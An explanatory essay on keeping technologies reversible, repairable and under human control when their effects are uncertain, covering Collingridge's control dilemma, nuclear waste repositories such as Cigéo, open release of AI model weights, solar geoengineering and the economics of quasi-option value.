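# Reversibility, repairability and meaningful human control when a technology's effects are uncertain

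## Deciding about a technology before its effects are known

New technologies usually reach the public before anyone fully knows their effects. Laboratory tests and simulations reveal some effects, but others appear only when many people use the product in ways and places that its makers did not plan for. Designers must still choose a design, companies must decide whether and how widely to sell it, and regulators must permit, restrict or forbid it, all without being able to foresee the consequences.

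One way to decide about a technology before its effects are known is to improve the forecast by studying the technology further and modelling its consequences, then decide based on the findings. Another is to assume that any forecast will be partly wrong and make sure people can notice and correct the errors. Advice to design for correction appears in the philosophy of technology, engineering, the economics of irreversible decisions and the debate on autonomous machines. In practice, this means introducing a technology on a small scale, keeping the ability to withdraw it, making its faults repairable and leaving people in real control of it.

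### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

A technology's effects can be unknown in several ways, and a safeguard that works for one may be useless for another. In *Safe-by-Design*, the philosophers of technology van de Poel and Robaey (2017) distinguish risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. One of their examples, a sunscreen containing nanoparticles (extremely small particles) of titanium dioxide, can illustrate all four.

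Under risk, people know what might go wrong and how likely it is. Suppose trials show that a sunscreen irritates the skin of a certain share of users. The maker can multiply the harm by its probability, weigh this expected harm against the benefit, and change the formula if the harm is too high.

Under uncertainty, people can name the harm but cannot put a meaningful probability on it. A manufacturer might suspect that particles in its product pass through damaged skin, yet have no data on how often. Engineers have long coped with such uncertainty by building structures to bear several times the greatest load they expect, or by putting several independent barriers in the way of accidents. They also add mechanisms such as the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver loses consciousness.

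Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some possible outcomes. For example, construction workers wore nanoparticle sunscreens while handling prefabricated steel roofs, and their sweat carried the sunscreen onto the metal, damaging the roofs. Even the most thorough skin tests would not have revealed this. Van de Poel and Robaey recommend guarding against such surprises with products that people can adapt after release, and whose effects they can monitor and trace to the source.

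Indeterminacy is different because the outcome is still open. Whether the sunscreen ends up on roofs, in lakes or on infants depends on how buyers use it, and studying the cream itself cannot settle that. Designers can try to rule out unexpected uses, but van de Poel and Robaey point out that users who are free to improvise sometimes catch hazards the designer never imagined, and that a tightly constrained product is harder to adapt.

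A technology can move from one of these conditions to another. Van de Poel and Robaey cite asbestos as a case of ignorance that nobody at first recognised. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but treats asbestos disease as a risk, with known effects and known probabilities, only from 1965. Decisions made in the 67 years between could not be based on known probabilities. Stirling argues in *Uncertainty* that governments present uncertainty and ignorance as measurable risk because they are under political pressure to justify their decisions.

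### The control dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the control dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and this is seldom the case. Change is easy early on, when the effects are unknown, but has become slow and expensive by the time they are plain. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have anticipated that air pollution or leaded petrol would become social problems. Today those problems are familiar, but the car is very hard to change.

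Economists call this late stage lock-in, meaning that switching to an alternative has become very costly, whatever the alternative's merits. Collingridge called it "entrenchment", and Liebert and Schmidt (2010) explain in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that it results from technologies coming to depend on one another.

Liebert and Schmidt show that Collingridge's dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and they observe that he was not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds the tension real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Many new technologies cause harm through emissions, wastes and energy use that scientists already understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the possible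 accidents are hard to analyse, but a limited number of technically competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection. Control has been harder where the harm works through an unfamiliar mechanism, where it depends on how people respond to the innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse capability with many uses. The article adds that regulation often arrives late and then catches up, but that this counts as success only if the delay does not lead to sudden collapse or irreversible damage in nature.

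### Collingridge's answer

Most attempts to escape the dilemma have sought earlier knowledge of a technology's effects. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, places several schools of technology assessment and "responsible innovation" in this group. More recently, *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) presents early prediction of alternative futures as one way out, alongside regulation that can adapt quickly. However, according to *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty*, technology assessment has not delivered the predictions of social consequences it was originally meant to provide, although it has been useful to public debate.

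Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects early in its life, so he turned to the other half of the problem, the difficulty of changing the technology later. He advised people to stop trying to predict better and instead prefer options with certain properties, four of which matter most here.

- A decision is corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, and if the mistake does only small harm that they can remove quickly and at little expense.
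- A system is controllable if those in charge can change its course effectively, in good time and at a low "control cost", which is Collingridge's name for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.
- A choice is flexible if it leaves other options open. Many small power stations, for instance, leave more room for a change of plan than a few very large ones.
- A technology is insensitive to error if a wrong choice, compared with the right one, makes little difference to the final result.

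The properties overlap, and Collingridge described corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as equivalent ways of viewing the same art. But they focus on different things: the decision, the system it creates, the alternatives that remain, and the size of the loss.

These ideas draw on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by proposing conjectures and trying to show that they are false, since nobody can prove a theory true. He recommended a similar approach to politics, in which people reform a limited part of society, watch for errors and learn from them. Collingridge extended the idea to decisions about technology. If no evidence available beforehand can fully justify a decision, and some decisions are bound to be wrong, then it is reasonable to judge a decision by how soon the people responsible would discover a mistake and how hard it would be for them to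 recover from it. Van de Poel draws on the same tradition when he describes the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with his remedy. On their reading, he wanted people to judge a technology more by qualities they can inspect now, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, and less by forecasts of its outcomes. They highlight what he called the "hedging circle", in which acting on a mistaken forecast makes it look correct. Energy planners assume high growth in demand as a precaution and build large plants to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Smaller-scale supply and energy efficiency then look riskier than building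 large plants.

Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how to give them influence over more powerful interests. They add that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with the rapid and wide transformation that problems such as climate change seem to require.

Croy raises a more basic objection. Corrigibility costs money, because someone has to pay for monitoring and for the capacity to respond, and early in a technology's life nobody can say how much. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, just as nobody could have foreseen the pollution. Counting options doesn't help either, since every decision closes some and opens others. The number of desirable options left is what matters, and identifying those requires prediction. The mistakes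 may also turn out to be trivial, or the goal may be so urgent that a less flexible route is reasonable, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS.

Collingridge replied to part of this by arguing that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right for comparing designs. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he used, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and an engineer can identify all of these from a plan. But ranking designs is not enough to decide how much extra to pay for the more corrigible one. Croy's objection still holds here, because that decision requires at least a rough idea of how bad the errors could be. Croy treats predictability as a matter of degree (the effects of the electric car were much easier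 to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908) and proposes only that, where knowledge is scarce, developers should make sure that some of the alternatives they pursue are corrigible.

Flexibility also cannot prevent some harms. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, gives the example of large-scale quantum computers, whose core capability could undermine the protocols that now keep data secure. Making the machines adaptable would not remove that threat. De Jong adds that designing for flexibility requires some foresight about what may need to change, so limited early knowledge remains a problem, though a smaller one.

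### Principles for acting without the facts

Three well-known principles offer guidance for deciding about a technology before its effects are known. Under the precautionary principle, authorities should take protective measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not yet established cause and effect. The University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* notes that the influential Wingspread statement also places the burden of proving safety on the activity's proponent. The futurist Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) shifts the burden of proof to those who propose restrictions, requires them to count the benefits a restriction would forgo, and treats action as a way of learning. Kevin Kelly goes further on his site The Technium, where he recommends trying a new idea immediately and testing it for as long as it exists. The writer Jamais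 Cascio, dissatisfied with both principles, proposed a "reversibility principle", which *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) quotes at length. It assumes that some knowledge will stay missing and calls for "a strong bias towards the ability to step back". Under this principle, for example, developers of genetically modified organisms should engineer them so that people can remove them from the environment if problems emerge.

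Precaution and proaction are less opposed than their names suggest. In his text, More tells decision-makers to prioritize irreversible or persistent harms over passing ones, and the Rio Declaration of 1992, a standard source for precaution, singles out threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Holbrook and Briggle conclude that the two principles differ less in policymaking than they first appear to. They also observe that people can use a principle either to guide their actions or to determine them.

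A decision rule, such as "do not sell this until you have proved it safe", determines what to do from the facts of a case. A design principle shapes what people will be able to do later but does not settle the present decision. If the sunscreen maker marks every batch so that inspectors can trace a damaged roof to its source, it makes later correction easier, but it still has to decide whether to sell the cream. Cascio presented reversibility in this way, as a heuristic to apply to every option, and conceded that the most reversible option may not always be the right one.

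The first of three design principles, reversibility, is the ability to halt further development and use of a technology and to undo its unwanted effects. It comes in degrees. The second, repairability, is the ease with which the people who depend on a working system can find and fix a fault. The third, meaningful human control, concerns who is able to do these things. It requires that the system respond to human reasons and that some person can rightly be held responsible for what it does.

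A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* doubts, for instance, that companies will willingly pull back from a harmful technology while it is profitable. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep the ability to change the AI systems they use, contrasts two arrangements. In one, a hospital's oversight committee has the authority to suspend a system, but the hospital cannot safely provide the service without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but no responsible body is required to consider even a well-founded complaint.

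## What makes a technology reversible

People who call a technology reversible may mean that they can change the decision to use it, remove the equipment or undo the technology's effects on the world. A government can change the decision in a day, but dismantling the equipment may take decades, and some of the effects can outlast the equipment by centuries.

Withdrawing a technology does not always reverse its effects. An army can stop laying landmines at once, but the German philosopher of technology Kornwachs (2021), in *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?*, cites a 1998 estimate that clearing the mines already in the ground would take about 500 years at the pace of the time. He says much the same of toxic waste dumps, space debris and plastic, where withdrawing the technology responsible prevents further damage but does little about existing damage. Effects can also fade while the technology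 remains in use. After governments banned leaded petrol, most of the lead in city air disappeared, although people continued to drive.

### Stopping and undoing

*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) gives the most developed definition of a reversible technology. It sets two conditions, and a technology has to meet both.

- People are able to stop the further development and deployment of the technology in a society.
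- People are able to undo the undesirable outcomes of its development and deployment.

Bergen starts from van de Poel's idea that introducing a new technology is a social experiment. Those running the experiment may learn that continuing would be irresponsible, and they then need a way to stop it and a way to deal with the effects it has already had. The effects that may need undoing include institutions and habits of thought as well as physical damage. Bergen mentions the secrecy and centralised authority that tend to accompany nuclear technology.

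Technologies become hard to stop through path dependence, a process in which earlier choices increasingly determine later ones. A technology gains a small lead, perhaps by accident. Wider use then makes it cheaper, engineers gain experience with it, and investors start to expect it to win. In an article on nuclear waste, Bergen attributes the difficulty of reversing course to "micro-irreversibilities", meaning what somebody would have to spend or give up to undo a particular commitment. The commitment may be material, like a half-built plant; institutional, like regulations that assume one design; or symbolic, as when a programme stands for a value such as safety. Where these commitments depend on one another, undoing one means undoing several, and the technology can become locked in.

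Undoing an outcome completely would mean going back in time, so Bergen ranks four practical strategies by how close they come to that.

1. Remediation eliminates the source of the problem and lets the affected system recover largely by itself. A river may clear once a factory stops discharging into it.
2. Reconstruction also eliminates the source, but people have to rebuild the earlier state. Restoring the land after opencast mining is an example.
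3. Containment leaves the source in existence and shields potential victims from it.
4. Compensation pays or otherwise makes amends to victims when even containment is impossible.

People should use a lower-ranked strategy only for what the higher-ranked ones cannot solve. Designers have to prepare for the higher-ranked strategies in advance, because if nobody can take a product apart or recover it, only containment and compensation remain. The ranking measures reversibility, not safety. Bergen accepts that a perfect container would protect people as well as reconstruction would, though it would be less reversible. Somebody who cares only about preventing harm therefore has no reason to prefer reconstruction if the container can be trusted.

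### Taking a technology back

Kornwachs calls a technology weakly reversible if people can replace it with another that does the job at least as well, and can dispose of the old one at tolerable expense. It is strongly reversible if they can switch it off, dismantle it and dispose of it without seriously impairing the larger system around it. An autopilot is strongly reversible, since the pilot can take over at any time. The powered steering of a fighter jet is not, because the pilot would lose control of the aircraft without it.

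That larger system includes what Kornwachs calls the organisational shell, all the arrangements a device needs to work. A refrigerator needs little more than a paid electricity bill, while a car needs roads, fuel, spare parts, traffic law and driving lessons. His typology therefore sorts withdrawals by how much people remove (a component, a subsystem, the shell or the entire technology) and how far they take the process (switching off, dismantling or also disposal). It also distinguishes between replacement by a new technology and replacement by an existing one.

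In a later seminar, Kornwachs arranged the scale differently. According to STIAS's *And what about reversible technologies?* (2022), he called a technology "fully reversible" when a better one replaces it, and "strongly reversible" when people can shut it down and use a parallel method. The 2021 version is more useful for planning a withdrawal because it shows how much people depend on a substitute. If people must build a replacement before they can give up a technology, they can't safely withdraw it until the replacement works.

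Kornwachs also draws practical advice from the typology. He wants engineers to think about how a product will be dismantled while they plan its assembly, and to keep the instructions for taking it apart available for as long as it exists. New equipment should be compatible with older and neighbouring systems so that these can take over. Any automatic system should in principle have an off switch, he argues, and he notes that some companies try to make the AI systems they sell indispensable.

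### Degrees of reversibility

Bergen's conditions refer to what people are able to do, so a technology's reversibility depends on its circumstances. A power station that is easy to close in a country with spare capacity may be very hard to close in one without. Because circumstances change, Bergen thinks that anyone committed to reversibility has to keep reassessing it.

Whether a technology can be reversed depends first on time. Commitments accumulate, so a withdrawal that would have been simple in the first year may be a national project in the thirtieth. The speed of reversal matters too. Turning German lignite mines into lakes and woodland can take several decades, and people living nearby must put up with the damage in the meantime.

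Similar technologies can also differ in how much they cost to reverse. Kornwachs observes that overhead power lines are easy to take down and buried ones much harder, and that clearing a wind farm is probably easier than restoring a valley behind a dam. But his phrase "tolerable expense" does not specify for whom the expense must be tolerable. Discontinuing a product may cost a manufacturer little if its customers bear the loss, and a generation may create waste cheaply if its descendants have to remove it. A claim about reversibility is incomplete unless it specifies who can reverse the technology, how quickly and at whose expense.

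Bergen concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable. A technology needs some stable parts and institutions to work, and these become harder to change as people keep reproducing them. The two conditions for reversibility can also conflict, which Bergen calls the reversibility paradox. A method for destroying dangerous waste may improve people's ability to undo harm, but require plants so expensive that nobody can afford to abandon the method.

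A flexible system allows changes to its parts or leaves other options open, a robust one keeps working under a wide range of conditions, and a resilient one recovers after a disturbance. The internet has all three qualities to a considerable degree, since engineers can rearrange its connections and it survives many failures. Kornwachs nevertheless classes it as strongly irreversible, because so much of the world's communication now runs on it that withdrawing it is hardly conceivable. A technology that copes well with faults may even become harder to give up, because people grow confident enough to rely on it heavily. Kornwachs also gives bunkers as an example of something comparatively safe but not reversible.

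### Geological disposal of nuclear waste

High-level waste is the most radioactive waste from nuclear power. It is either spent fuel or what remains after reprocessing, the chemical extraction of reusable uranium and plutonium. In geological disposal, operators seal the waste in solid form inside canisters and place the canisters deep underground in stable rock, surrounded by clay or other barriers. The goal is passive safety, meaning the repository should protect people without anyone having to look after it.

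The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency defines "reversibility" as the ability in principle to change or reverse decisions while a repository is being developed, and "retrievability" as the ability in principle to recover waste already placed underground. *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), an agency brochure, shows four possible courses: follow the planned path, continue on a modified one, re-evaluate, or go back. Both abilities apply to the period before final closure, which may last up to 100 years after the first waste arrives, and both decline as workers seal the packages in and fill the tunnels.

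The agency gives several reasons for retrievability. Later generations might want the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel, or discover how to make the waste less harmful. The repository might perform worse than expected. Public opinion might change, and the possibility of recovery might make people more willing to accept a repository.

Bergen takes up an objection by the French sociologist Yannick Barthe, who pointed out that most of these reasons grow stronger with time, while the waste becomes harder to retrieve. New treatment methods will probably take a long time to develop, and predictions of how the rock and barriers will behave become less certain the further ahead they extend. Closing a repository after a century removes the option of retrieval when people may be more likely to need it.

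#### Lock-in without a repository

Bergen also concludes that it would be difficult at best for the United States to switch to something else if geological disposal turned out badly, even though the country has never opened a deep repository for civil high-level waste. Its commitment to geological disposal grew through reports, laws and failures.

In 1957 a committee of the National Research Council judged deep disposal of radioactive waste promising and recommended it "without concern for its recovery". The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, adopted the idea and for years saw little need to study alternatives systematically. It proposed a first full-scale demonstration at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970, but abandoned the site two years later, partly because old oil and gas boreholes ran through the area. It then suggested storing the waste on the surface,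 where it could be retrieved. Opponents feared that the stores would become cheap permanent dumps. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and the government dropped the surface storage plan the following year.

President Carter's decision in 1977 to defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely narrowed the choice further. The country now had to dispose of unprocessed spent fuel, which stays dangerous for longer than reprocessed waste, and the new policy conflicted with more advanced fuel cycles that might have shortened the life of the waste. Congress wrote the commitment to deep disposal into law in 1982, with a target of 1998 for working repositories, and in 1987 limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on that site in 2011, but the government did not reverse its choice of technology, and a federal commission still recommended geological disposal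 the following year.

One could reply that engineers kept choosing deep disposal because it was the best option. Bergen admits that nobody can prove what they would have done with a better one available. His case rests on the history, in which money, expertise and law gathered around one solution and so helped to leave the alternatives underdeveloped. That makes lock-in plausible, but it does not show that any of the neglected alternatives would have been better. This hardly matters for Bergen's first condition, since a government cannot switch quickly to an undeveloped alternative, whatever the reason it was not developed.

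To avoid lock-in, Bergen recommends keeping other options viable, including outsiders and critics in the process, and preventing supporters of the dominant technology from controlling most of the knowledge and resources. These measures have to start early. By his account, adding retrievability to US plans for geological disposal did not reduce lock-in, and may have increased it by making the search for alternatives seem less urgent.

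#### Why disposal counts as containment

Geological disposal is a form of containment because the repository keeps radioactive waste away from people. Decay eventually makes the waste harmless, but Bergen does not count this as remediation, because it takes thousands of years, far longer than any organised human practice has lasted, and nobody is actively eliminating the waste in the meantime. Retrieval would move the waste elsewhere but would not destroy it.

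Partitioning and transmutation would come closer to reconstruction. Operators would separate out the most troublesome elements and convert them into shorter-lived ones, which in theory could cut the lifetime of the waste to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. This would cost more than a traditional fuel cycle and create its own safety and security problems, and the remaining waste would still need containment. Bergen objects to geological disposal because it makes a later change of strategy so hard. Repositories may have closed by the time transmutation works on a large scale, and even recovered waste would be difficult to process if operators had set it in glass or concrete.

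#### The case for closing the repository

Supporters of final closure see the same features as advantages. High-level waste remains dangerous for longer than anyone can expect a state or company to survive. While a repository stays open, its safety depends on people who maintain the tunnels, keep intruders out and remember what is inside. Nobody can guarantee that later generations will have the money, skill or political stability to do this. They also argue that the people who used the electricity have a duty to deal with the waste instead of passing it on, so they should close the repository once they have good reason to trust it.

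The fate of the American surface stores partly supports this argument, because opponents took seriously the danger that neglect would make a temporary solution permanent. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, considers it very unlikely that a loss of containment would force operators to recover waste urgently, or to recover more than a small fraction of it. They would more likely improve the barriers, or prepare another disposal route before removing any waste.

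The disagreement depends partly on whether one trusts rock and engineered barriers more than future institutions. It also involves a conflict between the duty to spare later generations work and danger and the duty to leave them a choice. People could still mine their way back in after closure, but Bergen regards closure as the end of any realistic prospect of recovery. An open repository offers a choice only to a society that is still able to look after it. This favours a long open period with a planned end, provided that the people alive at the time decide when to close.

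#### French law and Cigéo

France has chosen roughly that arrangement. Its planned repository, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres down in clay near Bure, in eastern France, and hold about 83,000 cubic metres of waste. A 1991 law began the research. In 2006 Parliament chose deep disposal with a reversibility period of 100 years, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026). A 2016 law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. This includes being able to recover waste packages for a period that fits the plan for operating and closing the site.

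The law also determines who may take the irreversible steps. Amblard and Salmon (2026) explain in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a report for the French Parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment, that the government can now authorise the repository's creation by decree. Before 2016, this required an act of Parliament. Parliament must now legislate after a pilot industrial phase and again before final closure. The creation decree would only set a framework, and separate permits would be needed for trials using inactive packages and then for radioactive ones.

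By September 2026 the Cigéo project still lacked its authorisation, for which Andra, the national waste agency, had applied in January 2023. In November 2025 the nuclear safety authority, ASNR, judged the file good enough for a public inquiry, although one of its commissioners told Parliament that Andra would have to supply further evidence later (record of the Assemblée nationale). The inquiry ran from May to July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions. Its commission then gave a favourable opinion with two reservations (nuclear-news, *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations*, 2026). The commission asked for stronger parliamentary oversight of the pilot phase, especially of that phase's limits in time and space. Its other reservation concerned the regular reviews of reversibility.

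Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) stresses that a favourable opinion permits neither construction nor operation. Amblard and Salmon thought the project might pass an important milestone in 2027, while the Autorité environnementale, which reviews environmental assessments for the state, gives 2028 as the date for the creation decree. The first radioactive packages would arrive around 2050 and the first high-level waste from 2080, and operations would end around 2150.

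These dates weaken the promise of retrieval. If the repository closed in 2150, the earliest high-level packages would have spent only about seventy years in an open site, and the last almost none. Barthe's objection therefore applies to Cigéo as well. According to Amblard and Salmon, France also set aside two alternatives, transmutation and long-term storage, and never explored a third, disposal in granite. Parliament will have the legal power to stop after the pilot phase, but it may have nowhere else ready to put the waste.

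French law addresses part of the cost by requiring the companies and agencies that produced the waste to pay for the repository from funds they set aside. In March 2026 the state raised its reference estimate for the repository to €33.36 billion, from €25 billion in 2016. If people later decided to take the waste out, they would still have to find another place for it.

### Publishing an AI model's weights

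An AI model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and whoever has them can run the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model over the internet, it can withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version whenever it chooses. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download.

A developer can easily stop publishing a model's weights by taking the file down, but this does not remove the copies other people have already made. Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it had no way to delete those already on private computers.

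Publication therefore weakens both of Bergen's conditions. The developer can stop distributing the model and working on it, but anyone with a copy can keep adapting and deploying it. Stopping completely would require an unknown number of people to agree, instead of one company. Remediation would require deleting every copy, and nobody could check that this had happened. If people use the model to attack computer systems, defenders can repair the flaws it exploits and victims can seek compensation, but the model remains available for further attacks.

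Kornwachs notes that people usually cannot recapture genetically modified organisms after releasing them. The same is true of model weights, though weights do not reproduce by themselves, and most users will abandon an old model when a better one appears. Abandoning old models reduces the harm from ordinary use but does less to reduce deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without newer safeguards has a reason to keep the old file.

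How reversible a model's release is depends mainly on who receives the weights. A developer that gives them to ten laboratories under contract can ask for their deletion and has some chance of getting it. After an open release, the developer has no list of holders to ask. An open release also protects legitimate users, because the developer cannot take away a tool on which they have built their research or business. A full assessment would have to weigh the loss that withdrawal would cause these users against the ability to recall a harmful model.

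### Stopping solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, average global temperatures fell by roughly half a degree Celsius, then recovered over the next few years as the particles dropped out of the air.

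Because the particles last only a year or two, operators would have to keep replacing them. To stop, they could simply keep the aircraft on the ground. The particles would soon be gone, along with many of their direct effects on sunlight and the ozone layer. Judged by its equipment alone, this would be one of the most reversible large technologies ever proposed.

The particles would offset warming without removing its cause. A programme might offset one degree of warming for fifty years while carbon dioxide continued to accumulate. If it then stopped suddenly, much of that warming would return within a decade or two, far faster than it would have built up without the programme. Researchers call this termination shock. Plants, animals and farmers would have less time to move or adapt. The climate would not return to its state before the programme began, because greenhouse gas concentrations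 would have changed in the meantime.

The ability to stop, in Bergen's sense, has to mean more than having an off switch. Operators could safely end a large programme only by reducing the cooling gradually over decades, while others cut emissions and removed carbon dioxide from the air. In Kornwachs's terms, the technology would resemble a fighter jet's steering, which the pilot cannot turn off in flight. A programme that offset only a tenth of a degree could probably end abruptly with little harm, but reversibility would shrink with each additional degree of warming that the particles offset.

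A brief interruption would be less dangerous than a permanent stop, because the particles already in the stratosphere would keep reflecting sunlight for some months. Another country with suitable aircraft could resume the work in that time. Termination shock would then occur only if everyone able to continue failed to do so for a long time, which makes it less likely. But this safeguard depends on several countries maintaining fleets and supplies for as long as the hidden warming remains. Each would have invested in the programme and have good reason to fear its end, so these precautions could also make it harder to end the programme deliberately.

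## The argument for keeping options open

Keeping a technology reversible usually takes extra money or time. A developer may have to build in a way to remove the product, maintain an older system alongside it or postpone the launch. In the 1970s, economists found a way to answer Croy's question of how much to spend on this when people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes.

A government considering a dam in a canyon can build it now, or leave the canyon alone and decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards building. These economists were mainly concerned with wild land, but the same reasoning applies to deploying a technology.

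The argument has four premises.

1. Once people have made the choice, they cannot undo it.
2. They do not yet know how good or bad its results will be.
3. They will know more later, whether or not they make the choice now.
4. What they learn could change which option they prefer.

Waiting has a value of its own because it lets people act on what they learn later, which they cannot do once they have committed themselves. Paying for a version of the technology that people can withdraw has the same kind of value. An ordinary expected-value comparison, which multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, leaves this value out if it treats the later decision as one that people have to make today.

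Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of waiting. In their view, irreversibility reduces the expected benefits of an act, and people should then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual, so an irreversible act can still be justified.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can deploy a new technology everywhere, but nobody could withdraw it afterwards. Deployment earns 8 in the first period. In the later period it earns another 20 with probability 0.6, or loses 25 with probability 0.4. The figures could be in millions of euros, and they include the effects on everyone, not only the company. Not deploying earns nothing.

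| Choice now | Learned before the later period | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | Makes no difference | 8 + (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 25) | 10 |
| Wait | Nothing | (0.6 × 20) − (0.4 × 25) | 2 |
| Wait | The truth | (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 0) | 12 |
| Deploy a withdrawable version that costs 3 more | The truth | 8 + (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 0) − 3 | 17 |

If the company ignores the possibility of learning, it values deploying now at 10 and waiting at 2, so it deploys at once. But if it will learn by the later period whether the result would be good, it can wait and deploy only if it would be. Waiting is then worth 12, which makes it better than deploying now. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 12 − 2 = 10.

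The withdrawable version is better still, because the company collects the 8 now and avoids the later loss. Before its additional cost, it is worth 20, compared with 12 for waiting and 10 for irreversible deployment. The company should therefore pay at most 8 for reversibility, or at most 10 if it could not wait, perhaps because the opportunity would pass.

Reversibility is worth nothing here if the company learns nothing about the product's effects. The later period is worth 2 on average, so the company would never choose to withdraw, and paying 3 for that option would reduce the value of deployment from 10 to 7. Anyone who pays for a way to withdraw a product therefore also needs to pay for monitoring it.

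Withdrawal usually costs something, although the example treats it as free. If withdrawal cost 10, the company would expect to pay 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the withdrawable version would be worth 13. The withdrawable version would still be better than waiting as long as withdrawal cost less than 12.5. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* finds that a firm that can reverse an investment freely only needs to compare current revenue with the current cost of capital.

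### The general form

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out the general argument in *Option Value*, using a two-period model. The symbols below are slightly simplified, and "deploy" replaces their "develop".

- *d*₁ is the choice in the first period. It equals 1 if people deploy the technology fully and 0 if they do not.
- *d*₂ is any deployment they add in the second period. It cannot be negative, because deployment is irreversible, and *d*₁ + *d*₂ cannot exceed 1.
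- *B*₁(*d*₁) is the net benefit in the first period, which people know.
- *θ* stands for the facts about the technology that they do not yet know.
- *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, *θ*) is the net benefit in the second period, discounted to the present.
- E is the expected value, an average weighted by the probabilities people hold in the first period.
- *N*(*d*₁) is the total expected value of a first-period choice if they learn nothing before the second period, and *L*(*d*₁) is its value if they learn *θ*.

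If people deploy now, they have no decision left to make, so learning cannot help them:

*N*(1) = *L*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]

If they wait and learn nothing, they have to choose the option that is better on average:

*N*(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)], E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]}

If they wait and learn *θ*, they can choose the better option in each case:

*L*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}]

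Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting:

QOV = *L*(0) − *N*(0) = E[max{*B*₂(0, *θ*), *B*₂(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*₂(0, *θ*)], E[*B*₂(1, *θ*)]}

This difference can never be negative. Whatever *θ* turns out to be, someone who chooses after learning it does at least as well as someone who chose beforehand, so their average result is at least as high. The general result is called Jensen's inequality. The difference is zero if the same option is best for every possible *θ*. If the bad result in the example had been a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 25, the company would deploy regardless of what it learned, so it would gain nothing by finding out first.

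The derivation uses only averages. It does not assume that people are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain 10 to a gamble worth 10 on average. A company that doesn't mind gambling should still wait in the example, because 12 is more than 10. Environmental economists also have an older concept called "option value", which comes from risk aversion and can be positive or negative, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. People who dismiss the case for waiting as timidity may be confusing it with this older concept.

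In this model, when deployment looks worthwhile on average in the second period, as it does here, people should deploy now only if the first-period gain, *B*₁(1) − *B*₁(0), is at least as large as the quasi-option value. In the example the gain is 8 and the quasi-option value is 10, so people should wait. Bernanke (1980) reached a similar rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. Under that rule, a business should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

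Quasi-option value is a correction for analysts who have replaced the range of possible futures with its average. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that anyone who has already worked out the best sequence of decisions has included this value. Those analysts should not add it again as a further benefit of waiting.

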